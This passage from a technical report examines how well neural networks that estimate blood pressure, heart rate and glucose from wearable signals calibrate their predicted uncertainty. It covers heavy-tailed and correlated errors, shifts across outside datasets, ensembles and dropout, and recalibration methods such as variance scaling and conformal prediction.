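The calculation also treats the finger-cuff error as independent noise in each reading. *Developmental Changes in Hemodynamic Responses and Cardiovagal Modulation during Isometric Handgrip Exercise* cites a within-subject variability of only 3.8 mmHg for systolic pressure from a finger cuff. If the total deviation is 11.7 mmHg and the within-person part is 3.8 mmHg, the between-person part is √(11.7² − 3.8²), or about 11.1 mmHg. The two figures come from different studies, so this is only a rough guide. A network could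 learn these lasting differences for patients in its training data.

Random reference error is probably a small part of the predicted variance in the surgical data. An error with a standard deviation of 2.3 mmHg contributes about 5 mmHg² to a total of roughly 240 mmHg². Raising the standard deviation to 5 mmHg to allow for transducer error would increase the share to only about a tenth. For a network trained on cuff readings whose errors have a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, the share would be about a quarter.

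Reference noise can also change with the signal. *The perfusion index measured by the pulse oximeter affects the agreement* compared ClearSight, a finger-cuff monitor, with an arterial catheter during surgery. Agreement was less precise when the perfusion index, a measure of pulse strength at the finger, was 1 or lower. A network trained on ClearSight readings could learn to predict a larger variance for weak pulse waves even if its estimates were no worse there. The predicted variance would then rank the network's errors well when they are measured against ClearSight, but less well when they are measured against a catheter.

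Researchers can estimate the random part of this noise by repeating the reference reading. If the difference between two cuff readings taken close together has a standard deviation of 7 mmHg, and their errors are independent, the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 7/√2, or about 5 mmHg. Researchers can then subtract 25 mmHg² from the predicted variance to estimate the error variance against the true pressure. A lasting offset doesn't show up in repeated readings, so measuring it requires a comparison with a better instrument.

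### Errors that are not Gaussian

Movement can ruin a heart rate estimate without leaving a clear sign in the signal. Suppose the network can't distinguish between a set of windows, but 90% of them have errors with a standard deviation of 3 beats per minute and the other 10% have errors with a standard deviation of 15. The mean squared error is 30.6, so the GNLL is lowest when the predicted standard deviation is 5.5 beats per minute.

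| Spread | Errors within one spread | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian target | 68% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 5.5 (correct variance) | 87% | 95% | 97% |
| 3.4 (chosen to fit the 68% interval) | 68% | 91% | 95% |

With the correct variance, the 68% interval is much too wide and the 95% interval happens to be right. If a developer shrinks the spread until the 68% interval is right, the interval that extends two spreads either side of the prediction misses twice as many readings as it should. No single spread gives the right interval at every level, because this error distribution has *heavy tails*, meaning that both very small and very large errors are more common than in a Gaussian with the same variance.

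QUMPHY found a milder case of heavy tails in Aurora-BP, a dataset of wearable sensor recordings with cuff readings. For a network that takes the raw signal as input, 68.3% of diastolic readings fell within one predicted standard deviation of the estimate after recalibration, which matches the Gaussian share. Only 93.6% fell within two, compared with 95.4% for a Gaussian, so 6.4% of readings were outside the wider interval instead of 4.6%. A Student's t distribution with eight degrees of freedom, scaled to match the share in the narrower interval, gives 93.5% for the wider one.

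Errors can also depart from a Gaussian in the other direction. When QUMPHY's networks estimated vascular age from the same dataset, one recalibrated version had 55% of values within one standard deviation and 97% within two. Errors spread evenly over a fixed range would give 58% and 100%. A network that predicted a middling age for nearly everyone would make roughly this kind of error, since the patients' ages cover a limited range.

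The ratio of root mean square error (RMSE) to mean absolute error (MAE) is a quick check for whether errors are Gaussian, because it is 1.25 for a Gaussian. In QUMPHY's results for networks that use images of the signal, the ratio was 1.35 for systolic pressure and 1.18 for vascular age. For a network using hand-designed signal features, it was 1.66 for systolic pressure. That network's MAE was 3% higher than the image network's, but its RMSE was 26% higher, so a few of its errors must have been extremely large.

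A high ratio doesn't prove that the Gaussian model is wrong, though. An equal mix of Gaussian errors with spreads of 5 and 15 mmHg gives a ratio of 1.40, yet a network that predicted the right spread for each would have perfect intervals. The standardised errors, z, are a better test because they remove differences in predicted spread. If they are Gaussian, 4.6% lie beyond ±2 and 0.3% beyond ±3.

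Some signals are consistent with two different heart rates. If a runner's arm swings 120 times per minute, the signal may fit a pulse of either 80 or 120 beats per minute. If the probability is 70% for 80 and 30% for 120, the GNLL is lowest at a mean of 92 and a standard deviation of about 18. The interval from 74 to 110 contains the true rate 70% of the time, so its coverage looks right, but the runner's heart rate is almost certainly not 92. A plot of signed errors for signal windows like this would show two clusters, at −12 and +28, which an average of squared errors would hide.

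Glucose errors are likely to be skewed, because the level has more room to rise than to fall. A Gaussian forecast with a mean of 90 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 30 gives a 2.3% chance of a level below 30, which would be a medical emergency, and the same chance of a level above 150, which is common after a meal. Sergazinov and colleagues report median errors in their glucose benchmark because the error sizes are right-skewed across forecasts. This skew shows that some forecasts are much worse than most, but it doesn't show whether upward and downward errors differ. To test for that asymmetry, a researcher can count the values more than two standard deviations above the estimate and those more than two below. If the Gaussian model holds, each group should be about 2.3% of the total. If many more values fall above than below, training on the logarithm of glucose may help, because equal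 distances on a log scale correspond to wider intervals above the estimate than below it.

### Student's t, mixtures and quantiles

A network can use another distribution in place of the Gaussian. The Student's t distribution has a scale s and degrees of freedom ν, which set how heavy its tails are. Its negative log-likelihood, apart from terms that depend only on ν, is

log s + ((ν + 1)/2) · log(1 + (y − μ)²/(νs²))

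The Student-t loss puts the error inside a logarithm, so extreme errors have much less influence than under a Gaussian. With ν = 4 and s = 5 mmHg, the gradient on the predicted mean is 0.2 for an error of 5 mmHg and only 0.1 for an error of 50 mmHg. Under a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg, the gradients are 0.2 and 2. The smaller gradient protects the mean from ruined recordings, but it can also give too little weight to a patient whose signal is clean but unusual. The standard deviation of the Student-t distribution is s√(ν/(ν − 2)), or 7.1 mmHg here, rather than s itself.

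Tan and McBeth's evidential glucose networks use this likelihood and have good coverage, but they were not compared with a GNLL network, so it is unclear how much the heavier tails helped.

A mixture adds several Gaussians, each with its own mean, spread and weight. It can represent both 80 and 120 beats per minute without putting the most likely value between them. For a chosen share τ, a quantile regression network outputs a value q and minimises

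τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below

For τ = 0.977, each mmHg by which y exceeds q adds 0.977 to the loss, while each mmHg by which y falls below q adds 0.023. The average loss is lowest when 2.3% of values lie above q. The upper and lower quantiles can be at different distances from the median, so the interval can be asymmetric.

Sergazinov and colleagues compared a mixture model, Gluformer, with a quantile model, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, on later readings from people in the training data. Their calibration score is the sum of squared differences between intended and observed shares, so lower is better.

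| People in dataset | Mixture | Quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 56 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 192 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 201 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The quantile model did worst on the two smallest datasets. Their size may explain this, because few readings determine an extreme quantile, but the models also differ in architecture. Bench and colleagues compared quantile training with the GNLL on the same networks, but they converted the quantiles to a Gaussian variance for scoring, which discards any asymmetry the network learned.

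Replacing the Gaussian therefore makes most sense when the standardised errors do not have a Gaussian shape. A developer who only needs to rank readings has less reason to replace it.

### Errors shared by one patient's readings

A wrong shape affects the interval around a single reading, while the shared errors estimated earlier for blood pressure do most harm when a device averages many readings. Suppose each patient has a lasting offset, with a standard deviation b of 8 mmHg across patients, and each window adds independent noise with a standard deviation w of 12 mmHg. The correct spread for one window is again 14.4 mmHg. For an average of n windows, the variance is

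b² + w²/n

A device that treats the windows as independent will instead divide the whole variance by n.

| Windows averaged | Stated spread (mmHg) | Real spread (mmHg) | Coverage of stated 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 95% |
| 10 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 69% |
| 100 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 9% |

Averaging 100 windows shrinks the stated spread tenfold, but the real spread only falls from 14.4 to 8.1 mmHg, so the 100 windows provide about as much information as three independent ones. If their average is 134 mmHg, the device would calculate about a 1 in 60,000 chance that the true pressure is above 140, but the real chance is 23%.

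The GNLL scores one window at a time and depends only on the sum b² + w², so it can't distinguish the offset from the noise. The loss would have to score several windows from the same patient together for the model to learn the two parts separately.

With 400 windows per patient, as in the surgical test set, w²/n is only 0.36 mmHg² in this example, so the standard deviation of the patients' mean errors is almost exactly b. The 144 patients would be enough to estimate b to within about 6%. Errors may also drift over hours as the sensor moves or the blood vessels tighten. Plotting the correlation between two errors against the time between them would show how long a device has to wait before another reading adds new information.

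A cuff reading reduces uncertainty about the offset, but more windows don't. One reading from a cuff with a random error of 8 mmHg lowers that uncertainty from 8 to 5.7 mmHg if the device weights the reading correctly.

Overlapping windows cause a similar problem over shorter periods. Sergazinov and colleagues trained their glucose models on randomly drawn windows, partly because windows that start one reading apart are highly correlated and slow down training. They still tested on windows that start one reading apart. Two neighbouring hour-long forecasts share 11 of their 12 target values, and each person's 16 hours of test data contain at most 16 forecast hours that don't overlap. One unusual meal can therefore affect many of the test errors.

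### Rare values and patient groups

Serious illness often shows up as an extreme value, such as a potassium level above 5.5 mmol/L, the top of the normal range. Such levels are rare in the hospital data of Upadhyay and colleagues, so the model has few examples from which to learn both the estimate and the variance for the patients who most need them.

The surgical blood pressure data may include very few patients with high pressure. If systolic pressure were Gaussian and each patient had one typical pressure, only about 11 of the 1,158 training patients and one or two of the 144 test patients would be above 160 mmHg. Even if errors were independent, 11 patients would be enough to estimate the standard deviation only to within about 20%. One or two test patients would hardly be enough to detect a standard deviation that was wrong by half.

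Estimates also shrink towards the average when the signal is uncertain. In the earlier example of a perfectly calibrated network with a spread of 15.5 mmHg, people whose true pressure was 160 received an average estimate of 130. At an estimate of 130, the network gives a 26% chance that the pressure is above 140. That figure is correct across all people who receive this estimate, but most of them don't have a pressure of 160. A device that warns only when the chance exceeds 50% will usually miss the people who do.

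A Gaussian can give too little probability to a rare, dangerous value even when its mean and variance are correct. Suppose that among patients with ECGs of a certain shape, 95% have potassium levels around 4.2 mmol/L and 5% have levels around 6.0, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each group. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 4.29 and a standard deviation of 0.56. It gives a 1.5% chance of a level above 5.5, which is a third of the real chance of 4.5%.

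Giving rare values more weight in training, as HypUC does, raises the estimates for people with high potassium, but also for people with normal levels whose ECGs look similar to theirs. If the weights apply to the GNLL, the learned variance fits a population with more extreme values than the real one.

There is little direct evidence on whether predicted variance is correct for extreme values. The closest is an atrial fibrillation test in which Bench and colleagues measured calibration separately for recordings with and without the arrhythmia. The larger network's ensemble had a calibration error of 0.013 for recordings without it and 0.186 for those with it. However, even perfect probabilities would appear miscalibrated when split by true class, and the test data came from only 5 people without the arrhythmia and 19 with it.

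QUMPHY trained separate networks on men and on women from the surgical database, then tested each on new patients of both sexes. The table gives the systolic MAE in mmHg.

| Input | Trained on | Tested on men | Tested on women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | Men | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Raw signal | Women | 13.3 | 14.4 |
| Signal features | Men | 13.8 | 14.6 |
| Signal features | Women | 14.1 | 14.4 |

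QUMPHY concludes that networks do best on the sex they were trained on. The table only partly supports this, because all four networks had larger errors for women, and the raw-signal network trained on women was the most accurate for men. Each value averages ten saved versions from a single training run, and only about 60 of the test patients are women, so differences of around 1 mmHg could depend on which patients were in the test set.

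QUMPHY did not report predicted spreads by sex. If the raw-signal network trained on women predicted the same spread for both sexes, and their errors had the same shape, the mean of z² would be about 18% higher for women than for men. A spread that was correct for both sexes combined would be only about 4% too small for women. This is a much smaller problem than treating 100 readings from one patient as independent.

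## Does the variance rise for new patients, devices and recording conditions?

For blood pressure, the predicted variance usually rises a little on data from another hospital or device, while the errors often rise much more. In the most direct test, a GNLL network's average predicted spread rose by 15% on one outside dataset, while its mean absolute error rose by 51%. Disagreement between the models in an ensemble rises more strongly than the predicted variance and makes up part of the difference.

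The predicted spread should rise and fall with the errors, so a larger spread isn't good in itself. If values for the new patients are easier to estimate, the spread should fall.

### Why the loss doesn't prepare a network for unfamiliar signals

Training minimises the GNLL only on the training recordings. Two networks that give the same outputs for all of those recordings have the same loss, even if one predicts a spread of 4 mmHg for an unfamiliar signal and the other predicts 40 mmHg. The architecture, regularisation and random initialisation determine which network training produces.

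Predicted variance can easily fall when a network extrapolates beyond its training data. Suppose that in the training data a stronger pulse gives a better estimate, so the network learns a spread of 16 mmHg at a pulse strength of 1 and 8 mmHg at a strength of 3. If its log-variance is a straight line in pulse strength, it will predict a spread of 4 mmHg at a strength of 5. A new sensor with a brighter light could produce signals this strong, and the network would then predict its smallest spread for recordings outside the range it was trained on.

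Sometimes new patients' signals resemble those in the training data but correspond to different blood pressures. The same pulse shape might go with 115 mmHg in the training hospital and 135 mmHg in a new clinic, and no method that uses only the signal can detect this.

Ensembles may help when new signals look different from the training recordings. Training pushes all the networks towards similar estimates for those recordings, but their estimates can differ for other signals. Monte Carlo dropout relies on a similar idea, since an estimate that depends on an unusual combination of features may change more when some units are switched off. Neither method is guaranteed to work, because networks with the same design and training data can extrapolate in the same way.

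Another approach is to design the model so that its variance rises on inputs unlike the training data. *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019) measures how far an input lies from a set of points that represent the training data, and moves the variance towards a preset value as that distance grows. For blood pressure, a natural choice would be the variance of pressure in the training set, about 361 mmHg² (19²). *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) instead trains the variance on artificial inputs from outside the data. On a synthetic curve, a similar method without this step failed to extrapolate correctly. Both ideas are easier to apply to a curve with one input than to ten seconds of PPG, where someone has to decide what counts as far from the training data.

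The broadest evidence on regression comes from images. In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) tested ten methods, including Gaussian networks and ensembles, on 12 datasets, four of them medical. For one of the medical datasets, they trained networks to estimate the volume of the heart's left ventricle from ultrasound images taken at the end of a contraction, then tested them on images taken just before a contraction, when the volume is larger. The methods were well calibrated when training and test data matched, but all of them became highly overconfident on many of the shifted datasets.

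Gustafsson and colleagues also tested models that could withhold a prediction when an image's features lay far from those of the training images. These models did well compared with the others but were still overconfident in many cases.

### Blood pressure on four outside datasets

Moulaeifard and colleagues came closest to testing this for PPG. They trained XResNet1d50 networks on the unseen-subject version of VitalDB, the surgical database from a hospital in Seoul. They then tested the networks on its usual 144 new patients and on four outside datasets.

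| Dataset | People | Recording length | Average systolic pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitalDB | 1,158 surgical patients for training | 10 s | 115 |
| BCG | 40, mostly healthy, in a laboratory | 5 s | 121 |
| Sensors | 1,195 intensive care patients | 5 s | 134 |
| UCI | 10,793 hospital patients | 5 s | 132 |
| PPGBP | 218 with cardiovascular disease | 2.1 s | 128 |

The networks can process shorter recordings because their last layers average the features over time. Testing on each outside dataset therefore changes the people, equipment, recording length and range of pressures at once.

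The researchers trained each single-network version five times and reported medians. For the GNLL network without dropout, the average predicted spread for systolic pressure rose from 10.92 mmHg on new VitalDB patients to 12.58 mmHg on PPGBP, while the MAE rose from 12.83 to 19.33 mmHg. If the errors were Gaussian, matching these MAEs would have required a spread of about 16 mmHg on VitalDB and 24 mmHg on PPGBP.

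So the network was already overconfident at the hospital that supplied its training data. If its errors were Gaussian and every predicted spread was too small by the same factor, about 50% of readings from new VitalDB patients would lie within one predicted spread, and 40% of those from PPGBP. The published Winkler scores are consistent with this estimate. A constant spread of 10.92 mmHg and Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 16.1 mmHg would give a 95% Winkler score of 97.6, and the reported median is 97.67.

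Bench and colleagues used the same architecture and the same split, and 64.9% of their readings lay within one spread. The choice of saved weights may explain part of the difference. Moulaeifard and colleagues kept the weights with the lowest validation MAE in 50 epochs, regardless of the variance. The five networks were almost equally accurate on new VitalDB patients, with an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the results) of 0.43 mmHg in MAE, but the interquartile range of their predicted spreads was 4.80 mmHg, nearly three times the rise on PPGBP. A developer who trained only one network could get a very different spread just by changing the random start.

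Part of the overconfidence on PPGBP was unavoidable. Suppose a network ignored the signal and predicted the mean and standard deviation of the VitalDB pressures, 115 and 19 mmHg, for every patient. If pressures in PPGBP are Gaussian, this network would have an MAE of 19.3 mmHg there, the same as the trained network's. Its root mean square error would be 24 mmHg, because pressures in PPGBP are higher on average and vary slightly more. Its predicted standard deviation would therefore be a fifth too small, even though it matches the training data.

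### Dropout and ensembles

The next table compares three versions trained with the GNLL. "Needed" is the MAE divided by 0.80, and "predicted" is the average total spread, which for dropout and ensembles includes the disagreement between their predictions. All values are for systolic pressure, in mmHg.

| Test data | Single: needed | Single: predicted | 40% dropout: needed | 40% dropout: predicted | Ensemble: needed | Ensemble: predicted |
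|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New VitalDB patients | 16.1 | 10.9 | 15.5 | 12.9 | 15.5 | 11.6 |
| BCG | 17.0 | 11.1 | 15.2 | 12.9 | 16.0 | 12.6 |
| Sensors | 23.4 | 11.7 | 22.4 | 13.4 | 23.0 | 14.6 |
| UCI | 24.8 | 12.2 | 26.6 | 15.1 | 23.9 | 15.6 |
| PPGBP | 24.2 | 12.6 | 21.4 | 14.8 | 21.1 | 16.9 |

Every version was overconfident on every dataset. Dropout helped most under familiar conditions, and it did so through the variance output, as in the earlier study by Bench and colleagues. Even at a dropout rate of 40%, the scatter between dropout predictions was only 1.9 mmHg on new VitalDB patients and 3.3 mmHg on PPGBP, where it made up 5% of the total variance.

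The five networks in the ensemble disagreed much more on the other four datasets than on new VitalDB patients. The standard deviation of their estimates was 4.0 mmHg on VitalDB, 6.2 on BCG, 8.1 on Sensors, 8.9 on UCI and 10.7 on PPGBP. On PPGBP, the average predicted variance corresponds to a spread of 12.6 mmHg, and adding the disagreement raised this to 16.9, compared with the 21.1 needed. This closed half of the gap on PPGBP, about a third on BCG and about a quarter on Sensors and UCI.

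The ensemble also had the best 95% Winkler scores of the three on the datasets with the largest errors, with 165 on Sensors, 173 on UCI and 131 on PPGBP, compared with 169, 208 and 166 for 40% dropout. Dropout did better than the ensemble on new VitalDB patients (79 against 89) and on BCG (87 against 92). Averaging also made the estimates more accurate, most clearly on PPGBP, where the MAE was 16.8 mmHg for the ensemble and 19.3 mmHg for a typical single network.

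The predicted spreads were more accurate for diastolic pressure. On PPGBP, the ensemble predicted a spread of 12.3 mmHg when 11.8 was needed, even though diastolic pressure shifted more there than in any other dataset. On Sensors, it predicted 10.9 mmHg when 13.9 was needed.

The squared-error ensemble shows how much the uncertainty estimate depends on having a variance output. It was slightly more accurate on new VitalDB patients, with an MAE of 12.18 mmHg instead of 12.33, but its spread was only 3.0 mmHg when 15.3 was needed. On PPGBP, its spread rose to 25.2 mmHg, more than the 21.5 needed. One outlying network could cause this rise. If four networks agree and the fifth differs from them by 63 mmHg, the standard deviation of the five estimates is 25 mmHg.

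### Was the ensemble's disagreement too small?

Some of the error on an outside dataset would remain even if the network were trained on that dataset. *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation* (Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff, 2025) lists the errors of a ResNet that other researchers trained and tested on each of these four datasets. Its MAE was 12.20 mmHg on BCG, 17.46 on Sensors, 16.59 on UCI and 13.62 on PPGBP.

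These figures allow a rough check on both parts of the ensemble's variance. On PPGBP, the locally trained network's error corresponds to a spread of 17.1 mmHg, and the ensemble's to 21.1 mmHg. The extra error from training elsewhere is √(21.1² − 17.1²), or about 12.4 mmHg. Ideally, the variance output would account for the 17.1 mmHg and the disagreement between the ensemble's members for the 12.4 mmHg.

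| Test data | Local error | Ensemble's variance output | Extra error from training elsewhere | Ensemble's disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | 15.3 | 10.8 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Sensors | 21.9 | 11.8 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| UCI | 20.8 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 8.9 |
| PPGBP | 17.1 | 12.6 | 12.4 | 10.7 |

The disagreement between the networks was about the right size and ranked the datasets in the right order. Most of the shortfall came from the variance output, which stayed between 10.8 and 12.6 mmHg although blood pressure was much harder to estimate in some datasets than in others. On this evidence, adding more networks would not have fixed the problem, because the average of their predicted variances was too small.

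However, the local errors come from a different network, and the result depends on which network is used for comparison. A second network trained on UCI had an MAE of 21.92 mmHg, worse than that of the outside ensemble, so a comparison with this network would show no extra error.

### Why did one network do worst on familiar data?

A result from QUMPHY seems to contradict all this. Its GNLL network, with 4% dropout, apparently estimated uncertainty more reliably on the same four outside datasets, where its systolic ENCE was 0.29 to 0.62, than on VitalDB test recordings, where it was 1.28.

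The two studies use different measures, but converting between them is easy if all the predicted spreads are too small by the same factor. The ENCE is then the needed spread divided by the predicted spread, minus one. The table applies this conversion to the 4% dropout networks in both studies.

| Test data | QUMPHY: MAE | QUMPHY: predicted spread | QUMPHY: reported ENCE | QUMPHY: ENCE from MAE | Moulaeifard and colleagues: ENCE from MAE |
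|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitalDB | 18.26 | 9.8 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 0.29 |
| BCG | 12.54 | 12.3 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Sensors | 17.76 | 14.5 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| UCI | 18.91 | 15.1 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| PPGBP | 16.72 | 15.4 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

The converted values are so close to the reported ones that the measure can't have caused the conflict. Both networks were overconfident on all four outside datasets, by broadly similar amounts. The large difference is in the VitalDB row.

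The training data hardly differ either. Both networks were trained on VitalDB, one on 1,158 patients and the other on 1,293. But the test recordings differ a great deal. QUMPHY used a test set named after the AAMI, a US association that sets standards for blood pressure monitors. The AAMI standard requires a test to include many very high and very low pressures, and *PulseDB*, which describes how these datasets were built, says the researchers selected the test recordings by hand to meet it. Across both hospitals in that collection, systolic pressure had a standard deviation of 27.8 mmHg in the AAMI test set and 21.0 mmHg in the training set, and its average was 13 mmHg higher in the test set.

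The VitalDB part is even more extreme. In the 2025 benchmark by Moulaeifard and colleagues, always guessing the training median gave an MAE of 29.85 mmHg on the AAMI recordings from VitalDB, twice the 14.88 mmHg on the ordinary unseen-subject test. The recordings come from the same hospital and equipment as the training data, so the signals resemble those the network was trained on, but the pressures are unusual.

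Even a perfect variance would fail this test, as it would any test that selects people by their true pressure. The perfectly calibrated network from the earlier example predicts a spread of 15.5 mmHg. When the true pressure is 30 mmHg from the average, the network is typically off by 20 mmHg, plus random variation of about 9 mmHg. Its root mean square error on the AAMI recordings would be at least √(20² + 9²), or 22 mmHg, which is 1.4 times the predicted spread.

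QUMPHY's network had errors of about that size, equivalent to 23 mmHg, but predicted a spread of 9.8 mmHg instead of 15.5. Two causes therefore contributed about equally to its high ENCE. Selecting extreme pressures made the errors about 1.4 times as large, and the predicted spreads were too small by a factor of about 1.6 even for ordinary patients.

QUMPHY offers a different explanation, that the VitalDB test data are larger and so more diverse. It gives their size as 536,358 recordings, but that figure is the total of the training, validation, calibration and test sets in the 2025 benchmark. The test set alone has 666 recordings, about as many as PPGBP.

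Stopping rules could explain why the spread was so small, but QUMPHY gives none for this comparison. The validation recordings probably come from the test patients. The validation and calibration sets have 71 and 45 people, which add up to the 116 in the test set, and QUMPHY's total of 1,409 people equals the 1,293 training patients plus those 116. If so, choosing weights on the validation recordings would have made the test results look better than they should, so it can't explain the high ENCE.

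QUMPHY's predicted spread rose by 25% to 56% on every outside dataset, while the errors on most of them were slightly smaller than on the AAMI recordings. The variance output seems to have responded to signals that looked different, but it could not detect unusual pressures when the signals looked ordinary.

### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

In QUMPHY's test, the total variance was about 139 mmHg² higher on PPGBP than on the VitalDB recordings. The scatter between dropout predictions, which estimates epistemic uncertainty, accounted for less than 5 mmHg² of the increase. The rest came from the variance output, which is supposed to measure noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. In theory, unfamiliar data should instead raise epistemic uncertainty and leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged.

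The ensemble of Moulaeifard and colleagues behaved more as theory predicts, with disagreement between its members accounting for about two-thirds of the rise. But the split depends heavily on the method. On PPGBP, with the same patients, architecture and loss, the epistemic share of the variance was 2% with 4% dropout, 5% with 40% dropout and about 40% with an ensemble.

In QUMPHY's separate study of the split, the aleatoric share was 93% to 100% and was highest where the errors were largest. QUMPHY suggests that the share may be a useful proxy for accuracy, but the evidence comes from only four combinations of network and dataset, all with dropout, and two of them have almost identical results.

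Jiménez and colleagues give a more basic reason for doubt. The usual estimates of epistemic uncertainty measure variation between networks. They leave out *approximation error*, which arises when no setting of the weights can represent the true relationship, and *estimation bias*, which arises when training tends to miss that relationship in a consistent direction. The variance output makes up for both on the training data, but in a new population with higher pressures, the bias can grow without changing the variance output or the epistemic estimate.

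Yi and Bessa cite Mucsányi and colleagues, who found that no existing method could reliably separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Yi and Bessa's own three-network method does better in a one-dimensional example, where the epistemic uncertainty grows outside the range of the training data, but that example is much simpler than data from a new hospital.

An interval depends only on the total uncertainty. Separating out the epistemic part would be more useful as an alarm for unfamiliar patients, and that part need not be large to serve this purpose. In QUMPHY's results, the average dropout scatter was 1.8 to 2.7 times higher on the outside datasets than on VitalDB, while the spread from the variance output was 1.2 to 1.5 times higher. QUMPHY says it is unclear which is the better indicator. Averages can't settle this because an alarm has to work on single recordings, so a researcher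 would need to know how far the values for familiar and unfamiliar recordings overlap.

### Deliberately altered signals

Outside datasets differ from the training data in many ways at once, so they can't show which difference the variance responds to. Altering a familiar recording is a cleaner test because the patient and the reference pressure stay the same.

QUMPHY's experiments with noise and filtering come close to testing this for blood pressure. However, QUMPHY explains the results by what the models could learn from noisy signals, which suggests that new networks were trained at each noise level. If so, the networks were already familiar with the noise, and the experiments don't show whether a network trained on clean signals would predict a wider spread when a sensor first came loose.

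QUMPHY tested unfamiliar faults in a classification task, the detection of atrial fibrillation, by adding 4, 8 or 12 seconds of simulated motion or poor contact to 25-second signals. For the detector that reads the raw waveform, sensitivity fell abruptly once a fault was present, but the share of decisions flagged as uncertain changed little as the fault grew longer. Changes in uncertainty did not always match changes in accuracy, although discarding the flagged decisions still removed many false alarms. Ma and Chen found a similar problem in regression from face video, where intervals widened with noise but their widths no longer ranked predictions by error.

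A simple version of this test would help explain the PPGBP results. Those recordings last 2.1 seconds, about a fifth of the length the networks trained on. A researcher could cut the VitalDB test recordings to the same length and rerun the existing networks on them. If the ensemble's disagreement rose from 4 mmHg to nearly 11, as it did on PPGBP, the short recordings would be the likely cause. If it barely changed, the cause would have to be the patients or the equipment. Calculating the mean of z² on the shortened recordings would also show whether the spread widened as much as the errors grew.

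## Can recalibration repair the variance?

Recalibration can correct predicted spreads that are too small or too large overall, as long as prediction errors are similar for the calibration patients and later patients. It can't help a network identify which recordings are difficult. Two blood pressure studies, probably using the same 45 calibration patients, reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether recalibration helps.

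All the recalibration methods leave the trained network unchanged. A researcher holds out a calibration set, separate from the training and validation data, and compares the network's predicted spreads with its errors on that set. The comparison gives a rule for adjusting the spreads of new predictions.

### Four corrections applied to nine recordings

Suppose the calibration set contains these nine recordings, in mmHg. The last two columns give the spreads after the first two corrections.

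| σ | Error | Error divided by σ (absolute) | Scaled σ | Isotonic σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | −9 | 1.80 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 7 | −8 | 1.14 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 12 | 1.50 | 10.6 | 9.5 |
| 9 | −6 | 0.67 | 11.9 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 15 | 1.50 | 13.3 | 15.0 |
| 11 | −19 | 1.73 | 14.6 | 16.7 |
| 12 | 14 | 1.17 | 15.9 | 16.7 |

*Variance scaling*, which these studies call temperature scaling, multiplies every predicted variance by one number, T. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, choose the T that minimises the GNLL on the calibration set:

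Σ [½ log(Tσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2Tσ²)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives T = mean of z². Here T is 1.76, so every predicted standard deviation grows by a factor of √1.76, or 1.33. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change how the predictions rank by uncertainty. If some standard deviations are too small and others too large, a single factor can correct them only on average.

*Isotonic regression* learns a function g from predicted variance to squared error. It minimises

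Σ [(y − μ)² − g(σ²)]², where g never decreases

To find g, isotonic regression goes through the squared errors in order of σ and averages neighbours that are in the wrong order. The second and third squared errors are 81 and 16, so both recordings get a variance of 48.5 and a spread of 7.0 mmHg. The method can therefore give recordings the same rank but never reverse their order. If the spreads were exactly swapped, as in the opening example with still and moving wrists, it would give every recording the same spread of 13 mmHg. That would correct the average size and remove the misleading order, but it wouldn't recover the correct order.

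The extra flexibility needs more data. The first recording gets a spread of exactly 5.0 mmHg because its one error happened to be 5. A simpler method, histogram binning, replaces the predicted variances in each bin with the bin's observed mean squared error. It can reverse ranks, because a bin of larger predicted variances can have smaller errors.

*Conformal prediction* sets the width of an interval directly. One version uses the errors divided by σ. With n calibration recordings and an intended miss rate α, the researcher sorts the scores |y − μ|/σ and takes the one in position k as q:

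k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The interval for a new recording is μ ± qσ. For an 80% interval, k is 8 and q is 1.73. Under a Gaussian, q would be 1.28.

*Conformalised quantile regression* starts from a predicted lower quantile and upper quantile. Its score is the distance by which the reference value falls outside them, or a negative number if it falls inside:

score = max(lower − y, y − upper)

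The researcher again takes the score in position k, then moves both ends of every interval outwards by that amount. For the nine recordings, this is the eighth score, 2.6 mmHg. The quantiles usually come from a network trained to predict them, but a GNLL network can supply μ ± 1.28σ. Because this correction adds a fixed distance instead of multiplying by a factor, as scaling does, it changes small spreads proportionally more than large ones.

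The next table gives the distance from the estimate to each end of an 80% interval for three new recordings. The intervals in the last row use absolute errors as conformal scores and do not depend on σ.

| Correction | σ = 4 | σ = 12 | σ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 15.4 | 32.0 |
| Variance scaling | 6.8 | 20.4 | 42.5 |
| Isotonic regression | 6.4 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Conformal, errors divided by σ | 6.9 | 20.7 | 43.2 |
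| Conformalised quantiles | 7.7 | 18.0 | 34.6 |
| Conformal, absolute errors | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

The methods differ most at σ = 25, which is outside the range of the calibration set. Scaling enlarges an already large spread, while the usual implementation of isotonic regression repeats its highest fitted value.

### What the conformal guarantee covers

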